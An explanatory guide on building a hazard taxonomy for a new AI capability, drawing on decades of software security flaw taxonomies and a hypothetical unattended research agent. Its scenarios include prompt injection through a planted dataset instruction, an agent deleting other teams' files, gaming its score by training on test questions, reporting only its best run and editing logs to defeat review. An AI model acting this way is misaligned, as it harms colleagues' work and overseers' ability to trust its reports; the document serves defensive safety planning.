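# How to build a hazard taxonomy for a new AI capability before there is incident data

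## What hazard taxonomies are and how software security built them

A hazard taxonomy sorts the ways a system could cause harm. Safety teams use one to decide what to test, where to spend money on prevention and what to record when something goes wrong. People usually build one by grouping past failures. A new AI capability, such as finding flaws in software or working alone for days, may have no past failures to group, but the people responsible for it still have to decide what to test before they release it. Software security researchers have worked on a similar problem since the mid-1970s, writing taxonomies of flaws and often criticizing each other's.

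### Hazards, flaws and attacks

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. An incident is an event in which the system contributed to harm. A frayed cable is a hazard, and a fire it starts is an incident. Many frayed cables never start a fire, so anyone who counts only fires will miss many hazards.

Security researchers make finer distinctions. A weakness is a type of mistake in design, code or operation that can make a system vulnerable. A vulnerability is a particular weakness in a particular system that lets someone break its security policy, the rules about what may happen on that system. An attack is a particular way of exploiting a vulnerability. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a 2005 taxonomy of coding errors by Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw, describes an example that includes all three. A function in Adobe Reader 5.0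 for Unix copied data from a document into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. Copying without checking the length is the weakness, and it can occur in many programs. The missing check in that version of Adobe Reader is the vulnerability. The attack is to send somebody a PDF that overruns the block and makes the machine run the attacker's commands. If a victim opens the file and loses data, that is an incident, but the vulnerability existed before it.

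Whether a feature is a vulnerability depends on a policy, so the same feature can be a flaw in one place and harmless in another. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of letting users install their own programs, which is plainly a security flaw on an air traffic control system but would be ridiculous to forbid on a personal computer.

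The security researchers Bishop and Bailey define an attack more strictly, as a sequence of authorised steps that ends in a state the policy forbids (quoted in Krsul's 1998 *Software Vulnerability Analysis*). On this definition, the system permits every step, and the harm lies in the final state.

### How a taxonomy differs from a list

A taxonomy is a set of categories together with the principle behind them and a procedure for assigning cases, whereas a list has only the entries. Tsipenyuk and colleagues reproduce what they call a good list of attack classes, by Cheswick, Bellovin and Rubin, which includes "stealing passwords" and "social engineering" (tricking people instead of machines). If an intruder phones an employee, pretends to be from the IT department and gets a password, the attack belongs to both classes. The overlap does no harm to a reader who wants a general sense of what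 attackers do. But somebody choosing between staff training and better password storage needs to know how many attacks fall into each class, and two people counting the same hundred break-ins could get different totals without a rule for assigning such cases.

Krsul used "classification" to mean sorting objects into classes, and "taxonomy" to mean the theory behind the sorting, including its principles, procedures and rules. Krsul complained that computer security authors mix the two up, and declined to call one published catalogue of attacks even a classification, because its author gave no procedure for putting an attack into a class.

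### What a taxonomy is for, and why an early one matters

Sorting flaws into categories is useful because different kinds call for different remedies, and choosing between remedies requires counting the flaws of each kind. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of intent. If most security flaws get into programs by accident, more code review and testing should reduce their number. If people plant most of the serious ones deliberately, review and testing will help much less, and the money may do more good spent on hiring trustworthy programmers or on penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in.

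A taxonomy, as Landwehr and colleagues put it, is not a neutral structure. It carries a theory of the things it sorts, and that theory determines which facts people record about each case. Facts that no one recorded cannot be counted later. Krsul gives an example in which the records came before the taxonomy. In 1997 Howard published a taxonomy of network attacks whose top level was the type of attacker. He took the attacks from the files of CERT, a centre that collects reports of internet security incidents, but only 0.8% of them came with that information, so the top level was blank for the rest.

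A taxonomy for a new capability is worth careful work even when little is known about the capability, because the categories will shape the forms people fill in, the fields in the logs and the tests people run. People can improve the categories later, but they often can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

### From RISOS to CWE

One of the earliest security taxonomies came from RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), a project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) wrote its report, *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, mainly for the people who ran government computer centres. They studied three operating systems. Two were the most common large systems in the federal inventory, and they chose the third, TENEX, partly because a detailed analysis of its security already existed. Landwehr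 and colleagues later counted 17 actual flaws that the report describes in reasonable detail.

The report has seven classes of operating-system flaw:

- incomplete parameter validation, where the system fails to check everything a user's program hands it;
- inconsistent parameter validation, where different routines check the same thing by different rules;
- implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data, such as another user's password left behind in shared memory;
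- asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization, where something changes between the check and the use;
- inadequate identification, authorization or authentication;
- violable prohibition or limit, where users can get past a restriction that the system is supposed to enforce;
- exploitable logic error, which takes in other mistakes in a program's logic.

The asynchronous class is the least obvious of these. In the report's example, a user asks the system to read data into the user's own area of memory. The system checks the address, finds it legitimate and puts the request in a queue. While the request waits, the user changes the address to one inside the operating system. When the request reaches the front of the queue, the system writes the user's data over its own instructions.

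Abbott and colleagues also distinguished four stages: a flaw exists, somebody learns of it, that person gets in if they have the skill and opportunity, and the installation suffers a loss if they choose to cause one. They compared the unnoticed flaw to potential energy. They argued that analysts should look for weaknesses before a break-in happened, because federal computers held personal records and waiting might itself violate people's right to privacy. This is about as close as the early security literature comes to the position of an AI developer before deployment, but the RISOS analysts had working systems to examine, with real flaws to find.

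Protection Analysis, a project at the University of Southern California, ran at about the same time and had a more ambitious aim. Its final report, Bisbey and Hollingworth's *Protection Analysis* (1978), describes an effort to make security evaluation cheaper and as independent as possible of the evaluator's skill. The project used past errors to create search patterns, which Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek's *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation* defines as formalised descriptions of types of error. The project recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and sorted them first into ten categories, then into four broader ones: errors of domain (a leaky boundary between protected areas), validation, naming and serialization.

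The search was hard to automate. The researchers also never published the full collection of errors, and Landwehr and colleagues report that it no longer exists. The four categories and some published examples survive, but later researchers cannot sort the hundred errors differently.

Landwehr and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, seem to have taken the lesson, since they published their cases. They collected 50 security flaws from the open literature, about a third of them in Unix, and described each one in an appendix. They considered the appendix as important as the taxonomy, and wrote that an unpopulated taxonomy "teaches us little." They wanted designers and analysts to learn from the record where to look for flaws.

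Their scheme classifies every case on three facets, or independent questions: genesis (how did the flaw get in?), time of introduction (when?) and location (where in the system does it show?). One of the 50 cases is a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form that a machine can run. Ken Thompson had described how to rig one so that it would plant a secret entrance in future versions of Unix and copy itself into future compilers. The flaw's genesis is malicious, since it is a Trojan horse that replicates. Its time of introduction is during development, when it enters in the machine-readable code. Its location is support software, outside the operating system proper. Each answer suggests a different defence, and a scheme with a single set of categories would have recorded only one answer.

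Of the 50 flaws, 32 were inadvertent and 18 intentional. Twenty-two entered during requirements, specification or design, 15 in source code, 9 during operation, 3 during maintenance and 1 in object code. Thirty-five were in the operating system. These counts do not necessarily mean that designers cause more security trouble than programmers do.

Landwehr and colleagues warn against generalizing from their sample of security flaws, which were "selected, not random or comprehensive". They used only cases that were already public and relatively old, partly to avoid helping attackers. If a system is missing from the sample, usually fewer people had tested it or its owners had been less open about what they found. They note that the numbers, if sound, would support taking more care early in development over boundaries between programs and over checking inputs, but they decline to draw any strong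 conclusion. This restraint is worth copying because the number of cases in a taxonomy depends partly on where people looked, and readers can't tell from the totals how much.

Early categories can also last a long time. Landwehr and colleagues based their categories of inadvertent flaws mainly on the RISOS and Protection Analysis classes, which were by then more than fifteen years old.

A year later, Aslam's master's thesis at Purdue University, *A Taxonomy of Security Faults in the Unix Operating System*, classified faults to organise a database, where each fault had to go in one place. In 1996 Aslam, Krsul and Spafford argued in *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults* that earlier schemes did not make clear how to choose a category, so one fault could fit several. They wrote yes-or-no questions for each category, such as whether the error occurred when a system resource was exhausted. They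 also built a prototype database of vulnerabilities from various sources, which they hoped would help people audit systems and detect intrusions.

They mainly divided faults into coding faults, which are introduced during development, and emergent faults, which appear when software meets its specification but still fails in its environment. An early version of SunOS, a Unix system, had an emergent fault. When a user ran a script, the system passed the script's name to a command interpreter, which treated "-i" as a request to open an interactive session. Both components met their specifications, but a user could create a link named "-i" to a script that ran with special privileges, run it, and get an interactive session with those privileges.

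Bishop and Bailey showed that a single flaw could fall into three of the classes in Aslam's scheme, depending on whose point of view was used to describe it. Tsipenyuk and colleagues nevertheless later judged the scheme the only precise one among those they reviewed.

Krsul's doctoral thesis, also from Purdue, revised the scheme again and applied it to more vulnerabilities. By March 1998 the database held 210 known vulnerabilities, compiled from official advisories, mailing lists, private collections and hackers' toolkits. Krsul wanted to find out whether statistical tools and machine learning could find patterns in them. The thesis also has a taxonomy of assumptions that programmers make about the conditions in which their software will run and that turn out to be false. For example, a password field might accept only eight capital letters because a programmer assumed that no computer would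 ever be fast enough to try every combination.

By 2005, large organisations were buying tools that scan code for security flaws, but they had no good way to compare the tools because vendors had no common names for the flaws. In *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, Martin, Christey and Jarzombek proposed a standard catalogue that would provide a shared language for describing flaws and a way to measure the tools. It became the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American research organisation MITRE maintains. The paper avoided the word "vulnerability" for the catalogue's entries because people were also using it for bugs, attacks, threats, risks and impact.

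MITRE already ran CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list of individual known vulnerabilities, and its staff had analysed nearly 13,000 of them. From that work they had drawn up a preliminary list of 290 types of weakness with more than 1,400 real examples, which Martin and colleagues took as their starting point. They describe a bottom-up method of collecting faults observed in real code, abstracting from them, grouping them, and only then arranging the groups. They also drew on older schemes, and those listed on MITRE's *Sources* page for CWE include RISOS, Protection Analysis, Landwehr's taxonomy and Aslam's thesis.

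### Starting with less

Every one of these groups began with known flaws, from the 17 in the RISOS report to the thousands behind CWE. Krsul distinguishes *a priori* classifications, which start from an abstract model, from *a posteriori* ones, which start from data, and puts the taxonomy of programmers' assumptions in the *a priori* group. Even so, Krsul had 210 real vulnerabilities available and Aslam's scheme to revise.

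Krsul hoped that taxonomies might predict cases nobody had yet seen, as the periodic table predicted elements before chemists found them. Such predictions would be useful for a new AI capability with no incident data, but chemists had plenty of known elements to arrange before they noticed the gaps. Krsul also judged that the earlier security classifications had limited predictive value.

Every security taxonomist had a stock of flaws in systems that somebody could examine. Much of the early work was a search for such flaws, which are real whether or not anyone has suffered from them. Someone building an AI taxonomy before deployment may have a design, perhaps a prototype and some test results, and must otherwise rely on hazard scenarios. A hazard scenario is a short written account of how a hazard could lead to harm, and it stands in for a real incident. Landwehr and colleagues included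 a case in their collection if a classifier could understand from it how the threat to security would work, and if the possible damage was more than superficial. A well-written scenario can meet both conditions, but it gives no assurance that the flaw exists.

One hypothetical example is a research agent, an AI agent that runs machine-learning experiments unattended for several days. A laboratory would give it a research question, an account on the shared computing cluster, a copy of the laboratory's code and a spending limit. The agent would write training code, start runs, read the results, decide what to try next and delete files it no longer needed. It would leave the researchers a written summary and a large folder of logs. The laboratory will not put the agent to real work for a few weeks, so there are no incidents on file, but there are already hazards. If the agent ran short of disk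 space, it might delete another team's saved models, and its permissions might allow every step. The laboratory has to decide now whether the logs will record who owned each file that the agent deletes.

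## Decide what is being classified, from whose viewpoint and for what decision

Suppose three people at the laboratory each write down a worry about the research agent and the shared disk. A security engineer writes that an outsider could get the agent to delete files by hiding an instruction in a public dataset. The cluster's administrator writes that the agent's account can delete files it does not own. A researcher on another team writes that two months of trained models could disappear overnight. All three worries involve the same few commands, but the engineer has described an attack, the administrator a hazard and the researcher a harm. If all three go on one list, the laboratory will count one problem three times and may not notice that removing one permission would fix most of it.

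People building a taxonomy can avoid this by deciding, before they collect any hazards, what kind of thing each entry describes (the unit), whose viewpoint it takes, how general it is (the level of abstraction), and which decision the taxonomy will inform.

### Choosing the unit

For the research agent, an entry could describe any of these:

- a capability: the agent can run experiments for several days without supervision;
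- a hazard: the agent can delete files that belong to other teams;
- a hazard scenario: on the third night the disk fills up, and the agent deletes a folder of another team's models to make room;
- an attack: an outsider plants an instruction in a dataset that the agent will read;
- a harm: the other team loses two months of work.

A single capability leads to many hazards, and hazards that have little else in common can cause the same harm. For example, the other team would also lose its models if the agent overwrote them by saving its own under the same file names, and that hazard needs a different remedy.

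Even careful taxonomists have classified different kinds of things together. Landwehr and colleagues counted Trojan horses and viruses as security flaws. Howard objected, and Weber, Karger and Paradkar agreed with Howard in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (2005), saying that if a system has a virus, the flaw is the defect that let the virus in.

Weber and colleagues at IBM wanted to build tools that find security flaws by inspecting code, so they classified flaws. They thought taxonomies of attacks and vulnerabilities were useful to system administrators and testers, who need to know how somebody might get in. But designers of inspection tools need a taxonomy that includes flaws no one can exploit because another part of the system masks them. Developers of highly secure systems want to find masked flaws too, because a later update may expose them, sometimes in a component far from the one that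 changed.

The same reasoning favours hazards as the unit of classification for an AI system before deployment. The research agent's account might be able to delete anything on the disk, while a nightly backup makes every deletion harmless. A list of harms, or of attacks that worked in testing, would omit this hazard. If somebody later turned off the backup, the laboratory would have no record of why it mattered.

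MITRE says in CWE's 2026 anniversary report, *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, that how people describe a security problem affects whether they focus on the adversary, the product or the underlying mistake. MITRE keeps separate catalogues for attacks, vulnerabilities and weaknesses.

Attacks are still the right unit for some purposes. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). It arranges them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack comes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, so the laboratory's security engineer should read it. But there is no attacker when the disk fills up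 on the third night, so a scheme built around the attacker's goals has no obvious place for that case.

### One flaw from three viewpoints

People can agree on what unit to classify and still classify it differently. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) showed this with flaws that were already well understood.

They took their strict standard for taxonomies from biology, where two animals of the same species always belong to the same genus, family and every higher rank. They defined a taxonomy as a sequence of decision procedures that puts each case in exactly one class. The classifier answers a question about the case, the answer leads to one branch, and the next question divides that branch again. If two competent people can answer a question differently about the same case, the scheme doesn't meet the definition.

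They were so strict partly because they wanted reliable counts of each kind of flaw. They also wanted designers to be able to use the record to anticipate flaws, and monitoring software to detect people exploiting them.

They tested Protection Analysis, RISOS and Aslam's scheme on two Unix flaws. One was in xterm, a program that opens a window for typing commands. On the systems in question, xterm ran with the privileges of root, the administrator account, no matter who started it. It could also log the session to a file that the user named. Root can write to any file, so xterm first checked whether the user was allowed to write to that one. If so, it opened the file and began writing.

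There was a short delay between xterm checking the log file and opening it. An attacker could name a harmless file, wait for xterm to check it, then replace it with a link of the same name to the system's password file. Xterm would then follow the link and write the log into the password file with root's privileges. Because the attacker controlled what went into the log, they could add a new account to the system.

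Nobody disputes what happened here. Bishop and Bailey nevertheless found that the class depended on whose side they described it from:

| Viewpoint | Protection Analysis | RISOS | Aslam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program (xterm) | 1c, improper change | 4, asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | 3a4, access rights validation error |
| The attacker | 1e, improper deallocation or deletion | 6, violable prohibition or limit, or 7, exploitable logic error | 1a, object installed with incorrect permissions |
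| The operating system | 3a, improper indivisibility | 2, inconsistent parameter validation | 3b1, inadequate serialization |

From xterm's side, the file changed after xterm had checked it, and xterm failed to make sure that the user had rights to the file it opened. The attacker deleted a file and reused its name to get past a rule against writing to the password file. This worked only because an administrator had installed xterm with root's privileges, which is why the flaw falls in Aslam's class 1a. From the operating system's side, checking a file and opening it should have been one step that nothing could interrupt. The system also applied two rules to one request, checking access with the user's rights but opening the file with root's.

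All three schemes have a class for bad timing, but RISOS puts this flaw in that class from the program's viewpoint, while the other two do so from the operating system's. Someone who translated cases between schemes by matching similar class names would misclassify this flaw.

The choice of class also affects the repair. A programmer could rewrite xterm to give up root's privileges before opening the log. An administrator could install it without those privileges, if it could still work without them. The operating system's developers could provide a single operation that checks and opens a file, which would help every program with the same problem. An organisation that counted flaws from only one of these viewpoints would tend to hear about only one of these repairs.

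The other flaw was in fingerd, a program that answered network requests for information about a computer's users. Like Adobe Reader, it copied data without checking the length, and in 1988 the Morris worm, one of the first to spread across the internet, used this flaw to break into machines. From the program's viewpoint, the flaw is the missing length check, while from the operating system's viewpoint, it is that the computer ran incoming data as instructions. Bishop and Bailey could again classify the flaw in more than one way under each of the three schemes.

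Bishop and Bailey picked these two flaws to make a point, and two examples can't show how often this happens. But both flaws were well documented, and the schemes still failed on them. A hazard scenario for an AI system leaves much more for the reader to fill in, so people probably won't agree on it more readily.

### Levels of abstraction

Bishop and Bailey named a second cause of disagreement. People can describe a system at several levels, from lines of code up to the overall design, and the same flaw may belong to a different class at each level.

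Weber and colleagues give an example of a flaw that can be classified in two ways. One programmer writes a component and another writes code that uses it. The description of how to call the component is vague, so each assumes that the other will check the input, and neither does. The flaw is a missing check if we look only at the two pieces of code, but if we also consider the description, it is a bad specification and neither programmer did anything wrong.

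CWE deals with this by labelling its levels, which MITRE explains in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to the CWE entries that matter for AI. A class is very abstract and usually independent of any language or technology. A base weakness has enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it. A variant usually belongs to a particular language or technology. MITRE also estimates how many of five dimensions (behaviour, property, technology, language and resource) an entry specifies at each level: one or two for a class, two or three for a base weakness, and three to five for a variant. Because these ranges overlap, the count would not satisfy Bishop and Bailey as a decision procedure, but an analyst can use it to judge roughly how much detail to include.

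An analyst could also describe the research agent's disk problem at different levels. The clean-up command matches folder names too loosely, the agent's account can delete other teams' files, or the laboratory lets an unsupervised agent work on shared storage. All three can be true at once. If one analyst lists hazards at the level of commands and another at the level of the whole design, their lists for the same system will have very different lengths.

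### Whether a flaw may have two labels

Weber and colleagues accepted only part of this criticism. They chose a single viewpoint and described every flaw from the side of the flawed system, never the attacker's. They also treated the operating system as another component of that system. Because these rules are written down, analysts no longer have to settle the differences between the rows for xterm for themselves.

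They agreed that levels of abstraction produce different classifications but denied that this was necessarily a defect. They judged a taxonomy by whether it was useful for its intended purpose. A flaw that comes from a vague specification can go in two categories because people can find and fix it in two places. They could have given it a single classification by calling it a design error, but that would have put it outside their scope and excluded a frequent source of security problems over what they called "semantic quibbles."

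Their purpose also determined what they left out. Their tools would read code, so they excluded configuration errors, which do not show up in code. They also excluded the misuse of cryptography, even though they considered it a serious problem, because it is easier to find by reading the design documents.

Bishop and Bailey wanted totals that would show where to spend effort, and totals are hard to interpret when some flaws are counted twice. Weber and colleagues wanted to know which techniques would catch which flaws, and a second label adds information for that purpose. A taxonomy for a new AI capability has almost nothing to count in its first months, so Weber and colleagues have the stronger argument at first. Bishop and Bailey's argument becomes stronger once there are incidents to total. It seems sensible to fix one viewpoint from the beginning, allow a second label only where there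 is a second place to make a repair, and record which cases have two labels.

Landwehr and colleagues also gave each flaw several labels, but those labels answered separate questions about how, when and where. If two people answer the same question differently because the viewpoint was never stated, adding more facets will not resolve the conflict.

CWE arranges the same list of weaknesses into several hierarchies so that readers can navigate it from their own point of view, including one for software developers, one for hardware designers and one for researchers. Version 5.0, which MITRE released in October 2026, also added a formal way to mark two weaknesses as overlapping, though MITRE expects this to be uncommon (CWE, 2026).

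### Attacks and weaknesses in AI systems

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on how people report security flaws, cites a claim that AI security is where cybersecurity was thirty years ago, about when Bishop and Bailey were writing. The claim looks about right on the question of what to classify.

MITRE added its guide to AI weaknesses in April 2026, with version 4.20 of CWE. In a note on one of the guide's two groups of entries, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE concedes that it is still hard to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses underneath them, even after many discussions in CWE's working group on AI. The reason it gives is that much of the latest research has concentrated on attacks or on describing how AI systems work.

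In the rest of the note, MITRE says it thinks the distinction between language models and other software matters less than AI researchers suppose. Researchers tend to treat the mixing of control and data as special to language models, because a model receives the text it should obey and the text it should only read in the same form. CWE mostly describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, regardless of whether that behaviour came from the design, the code, the configuration or the training data. MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve ordinary weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

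CWE version 5.0 does not seem to have resolved the difficulty. MITRE's list of changes to this entry includes new mapping notes and a new type, but no change to the note about attacks and weaknesses.

Prompt injection is an example of this difficulty. It means getting a model to follow instructions that somebody has placed in the text it reads, like the instruction in the engineer's dataset. CWE version 4.20 lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name for weakness 1427, which covers products that build prompts in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's directions. But CWE's advice on the neighbouring entry, 1426, describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many weaknesses. An analyst who searched for the term could reasonably file a case under 1427 without looking for other weaknesses.

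The advice on weakness 1426 suits the research agent better. The planted instruction causes damage because the agent reads dataset text and the laboratory's directions together (weakness 1427), because nothing checks the agent's commands before they run (1426), and because its account has more privileges than the job needs (250, "execution with unnecessary privileges"). CWE also calls weakness 250 "excessive agency", though the entry was in the catalogue long before AI agents were a concern. Each weakness has its own remedy, and limiting the account's privileges would also protect the other team's models when no attacker was involved.

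The boundary between AI weaknesses and ordinary ones has also been unstable. In version 4.20, the guide contains 17 weaknesses, only four of which are in the AI-specific group. Three of those four are also in the other group, which MITRE describes as general weaknesses that often appear in products without any AI. That description doesn't seem to fit a weakness in how a product prompts a language model. MITRE revised that group's relationships in version 5.0.

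According to an older version of *CWE 1426*, kept by the vulnerability database GCVE, early research on a new technology typically focuses on attacks, their effects and ways to limit them rather than on root causes. People who build an early taxonomy from published research will therefore collect mostly attacks. For each attack, they should ask what condition allowed it to work and enter that condition as the hazard. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the list of individual vulnerabilities, record a call for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits in AI products. They also record an observation that most of the issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models.

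### Where the comparison with software flaws strains

The three viewpoints put the xterm flaw in different classes, but it is a flaw from all three because everyone agreed that ordinary users must not write to the password file. Calling something a vulnerability presupposes a security policy of this kind, and no such policy exists for many AI hazards.

Suppose the research agent tries 400 settings, finds one that works well and reports only that one in its summary. It had permission for every run and did not break into any system. Some researchers would call the summary misleading, and others would say they do the same thing. The laboratory has to decide whether this is a fault before anyone can argue about which class it belongs to.

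Existing security rules are little help with such cases. OpenAI's November 2025 policy on assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its products covers technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data (OpenAI, 2025). Those three criteria suit most security purposes, but they don't cover a selective summary, which doesn't leak secrets, corrupt files or shut down a system.

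To decide whether a problem with a model should get a CVE number, NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model. It says the answer to both is almost always no, because machine learning systems in general are susceptible to poisoned data and hostile inputs. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in fewer recorded vulnerabilities, but its reasoning is fair for a register of flaws that can be fixed one at a time. The reasoning does not carry over to a hazard taxonomy. If every available model might obey a planted instruction, the laboratory cannot avoid the hazard by switching models, but it can still remove the agent's ability to delete.

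The agent's own role is harder to classify. Bishop and Bailey could separate the attacker from the program because a person supplied the plan and xterm carried out its instructions. The research agent decides what to do next, so it could reach a forbidden state through a series of authorised steps with no outsider involved. This would meet their definition of an attack even though there was no attacker.

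This affects how the laboratory tests for hazards, even if no one can say whether an agent intends anything. Aslam objected to classifying flaws by intent because a programmer's motives are hard to establish. Weber and colleagues replied that intent still affects which detection methods work. They described a tool that checks whether a program compares numbers from users against some limit, but not whether the limit is right. It found many accidental flaws, but a programmer who wanted to hide a flaw could defeat it by adding a useless comparison. Similarly, a search of the agent's logs would find careless deletions but would be poor protection against an agent that could edit the logs. A taxonomy therefore has to make clear whether the laboratory is relying on the agent's cooperation, though it does not have to settle what the agent intends.

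### A statement for the research agent

The laboratory could put its choices at the front of the taxonomy like this:

> This taxonomy classifies hazards. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the research agent, or of the accounts, tools and storage it uses, that could plausibly lead to harm. Attacks, accidents and harms appear only in the scenarios attached to a hazard. We describe each hazard from the viewpoint of the whole system that the laboratory runs, including the agent, but we do not accept the agent's own account of its actions as evidence. In each entry, we name one thing the agent can do or fail to do, the permission, tool or missing check that makes it possible, and the laboratory rule it would break. If there is no such rule, we mark the entry "no rule yet", and the head of the laboratory either writes one or accepts the behaviour. The head of the laboratory will use the taxonomy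 before the first unattended run to decide which permissions to withdraw, which tests to require and which events to log.

The viewpoint follows Weber and colleagues for a similar reason, which is that the laboratory controls the agent's permissions, tools and storage, and can repair any of them. However, the security engineer will not find all the ways an outsider could reach the agent in one place, and may want to keep a separate list of attacks with references to the hazards they exploit. The taxonomy also contains little about people outside the laboratory who might be harmed by its research. A taxonomy for a regulator would probably need a different viewpoint.

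The three notes about the shared disk become one entry: the agent can delete other teams' files because its account has permission and nothing checks who owns them. The engineer's planted instruction and the full disk on the third night become two scenarios under that entry, and the harm in both is the loss of the researcher's models. The selective summary gets its own entry, marked "no rule yet."

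The statement also shows that, before the first run, the laboratory should set up the logs to record who owned each file the agent deletes. The agent is supposed to delete files it no longer needs, so a reviewer who saw only file names could not tell this hazard from ordinary tidying.

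## Predict hazards from the properties of the new system

The laboratory has an entry about deleted files because three people happened to worry about the shared disk. The research agent may have other parts that are just as dangerous but that nobody has considered. A more systematic approach is to list the agent's properties, find older systems that share some of them, and ask what went wrong with those systems.

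Vanden Berghe and Riordan (2005), in *A Vulnerability Taxonomy Methodology applied to Web Services*, turned this approach into a procedure for predicting security flaws in web services, which are programs that other programs call over a network. For example, a travel agency's software might ask an airline's web service for free seats. In 2005 so few web services were running that there was hardly any record of how they failed. Vanden Berghe and Riordan therefore took flaws from older software and estimated how likely a variant of each was to appear in web services.

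### Two assumptions

Vanden Berghe and Riordan first assume that it makes sense to attribute a flaw to the properties of a system, as well as to the particular program that has it. They compare this to epidemiology, in which researchers attribute a disease to a population instead of an individual. Copying without a length check, as in Adobe Reader, is common in programs written in C. They say the two go together often enough that people should check C programs for the flaw, but not that C causes it, since poor testing and careless development also contribute. The properties can also be non-technical, such as how much a system's users know about security.

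The second assumption is that flaws in a new technology will mostly be variants of old ones. Several new vulnerabilities appeared every day on the mailing list Bugtraq, but very few were fundamentally new. For example, many programs build a database query by joining their own text to something a user typed. A user who types SQL code can sometimes get the database to run it, an attack called SQL injection. Programs query XML data in a similar language, XPath, so Vanden Berghe and Riordan expected XPath injection in web services.

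### From properties to scores

The first step is to split the system into components small enough that an analyst can answer yes or no when asked whether each one has a given property. For web services, Vanden Berghe and Riordan used four components: the client that makes a request, the directory where it looks up services, the service, and the back-end systems behind it, such as databases. They also treated the links between components as having their own properties, such as whether one end trusts the other.

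Next they chose 17 properties. Some came from the concept of a web service, such as messages in XML and the ability to find new services automatically. Others were true of most web services in practice, such as running in an environment like Java that manages memory for the programmer. Including an irrelevant property does no harm at this stage because it won't influence any flaw.

They then selected past vulnerabilities from Bugtraq. They first discarded those whose descriptions were too poor to reveal the cause, then those with no bearing on distributed software. From the rest they picked 54 that together covered every class, without trying to match how often each kind occurred. Buffer overflows, like the one in Adobe Reader, made up a large part of Bugtraq's record, but this partly reflected how people had written software in the past.

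For each vulnerability, they judged whether each property made it more likely (+1), made no difference (0) or made it less likely (−1). For each component, they recorded whether the property was present (+1), absent (0) or replaced by its opposite (−1). They scored each vulnerability in a component by multiplying the two numbers for each property and adding the results.

The laboratory could do this for the research agent with three properties, three hazards and two components. The web-reading tool fetches papers, code and datasets, and the experiment runner starts training runs on files already on the cluster. "Gaming the score" means the agent raises the number used to judge its work without doing what the researchers wanted, for instance by training a model on the test questions. An operator's slip is a mistake a researcher makes while intervening during a run.

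| | Unattended | Reads outside text | Scored automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence on the hazard** | | | |
| Planted instructions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaming the score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Operator's slip | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Presence in the component** | | | |
| Web-reading tool | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Experiment runner | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The web-reading tool has −1 in the last column because researchers judge its reading notes by hand after the run, which is the opposite of automatic scoring. For planted instructions in that tool, the sum is (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 2. The other sums work the same way:

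| Hazard | Web-reading tool | Experiment runner |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 2 | 1 |
| Gaming the score | 0 | 2 |
| Operator's slip | −1 | −1 |

The table of scores is the matrix product *V* × *P*, where *V* holds the influence of each property on each hazard and *P* holds the presence of each property in each component. Two negative entries multiply to give a positive score. For example, an environment that manages memory makes buffer overflows less likely (−1), and a back-end system written in C has the opposite property (−1), so it gets +1 for buffer overflows.

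The laboratory can use the hazard scores to decide where to look first. Here, it would start by testing the web-reading tool with planted instructions and checking the experiment runner for gamed scores. The hazard scores are not probabilities, so a score of 2 does not mean a hazard is twice as likely as one with a score of 1.

To summarise their 54 rows, Vanden Berghe and Riordan multiplied the scores by a third matrix, which recorded the Bugtraq class of each vulnerability, and adjusted for the number of vulnerabilities in each class. Otherwise, a class could have ranked highest merely because they had picked more examples of it.

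### What the scores showed for web services

Input validation errors, in which a program accepts data it should have checked, scored high in every component and on every link. SQL had a good defence against injection, the prepared statement, which keeps the programmer's command separate from the user's data. Vanden Berghe and Riordan pointed out that XPath had no standard equivalent.

They also warned about software libraries that let an XML document include material from elsewhere. An attacker could enter an instruction to include a password file where the service expected a name. When the service processed this input, the library would fetch the file. The attacker would not need direct access to the file because a trusted program would make the request.

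The results for buffer overflows were less obvious. Web services were unlikely to contain overflows because programmers mostly wrote them in languages that manage memory. But the back-end systems were often written in C or C++, and a web service could pass an attack on to them without being vulnerable itself. The most direct route, from the client through the service, was fairly hard to use because services tend not to trust clients. The scores suggested that an attack through the directory was more likely to succeed.

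The small matrix for the research agent has no columns for links between components, and it should have at least one. A planted instruction enters through the web-reading tool but causes harm when the experiment runner carries it out. If the runner treats the reading notes as trusted because they come from another part of the same agent, the link between the two needs its own column.

### Whether the predictions came true

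Vanden Berghe and Riordan had too little data on web services to check their predictions. They suggested applying the method to an established technology without using any knowledge of its flaws, then comparing the scores with the record, but they did not do this. In their conclusion, they nevertheless describe the results as validating the method, a stronger claim than they make in their section on validation.

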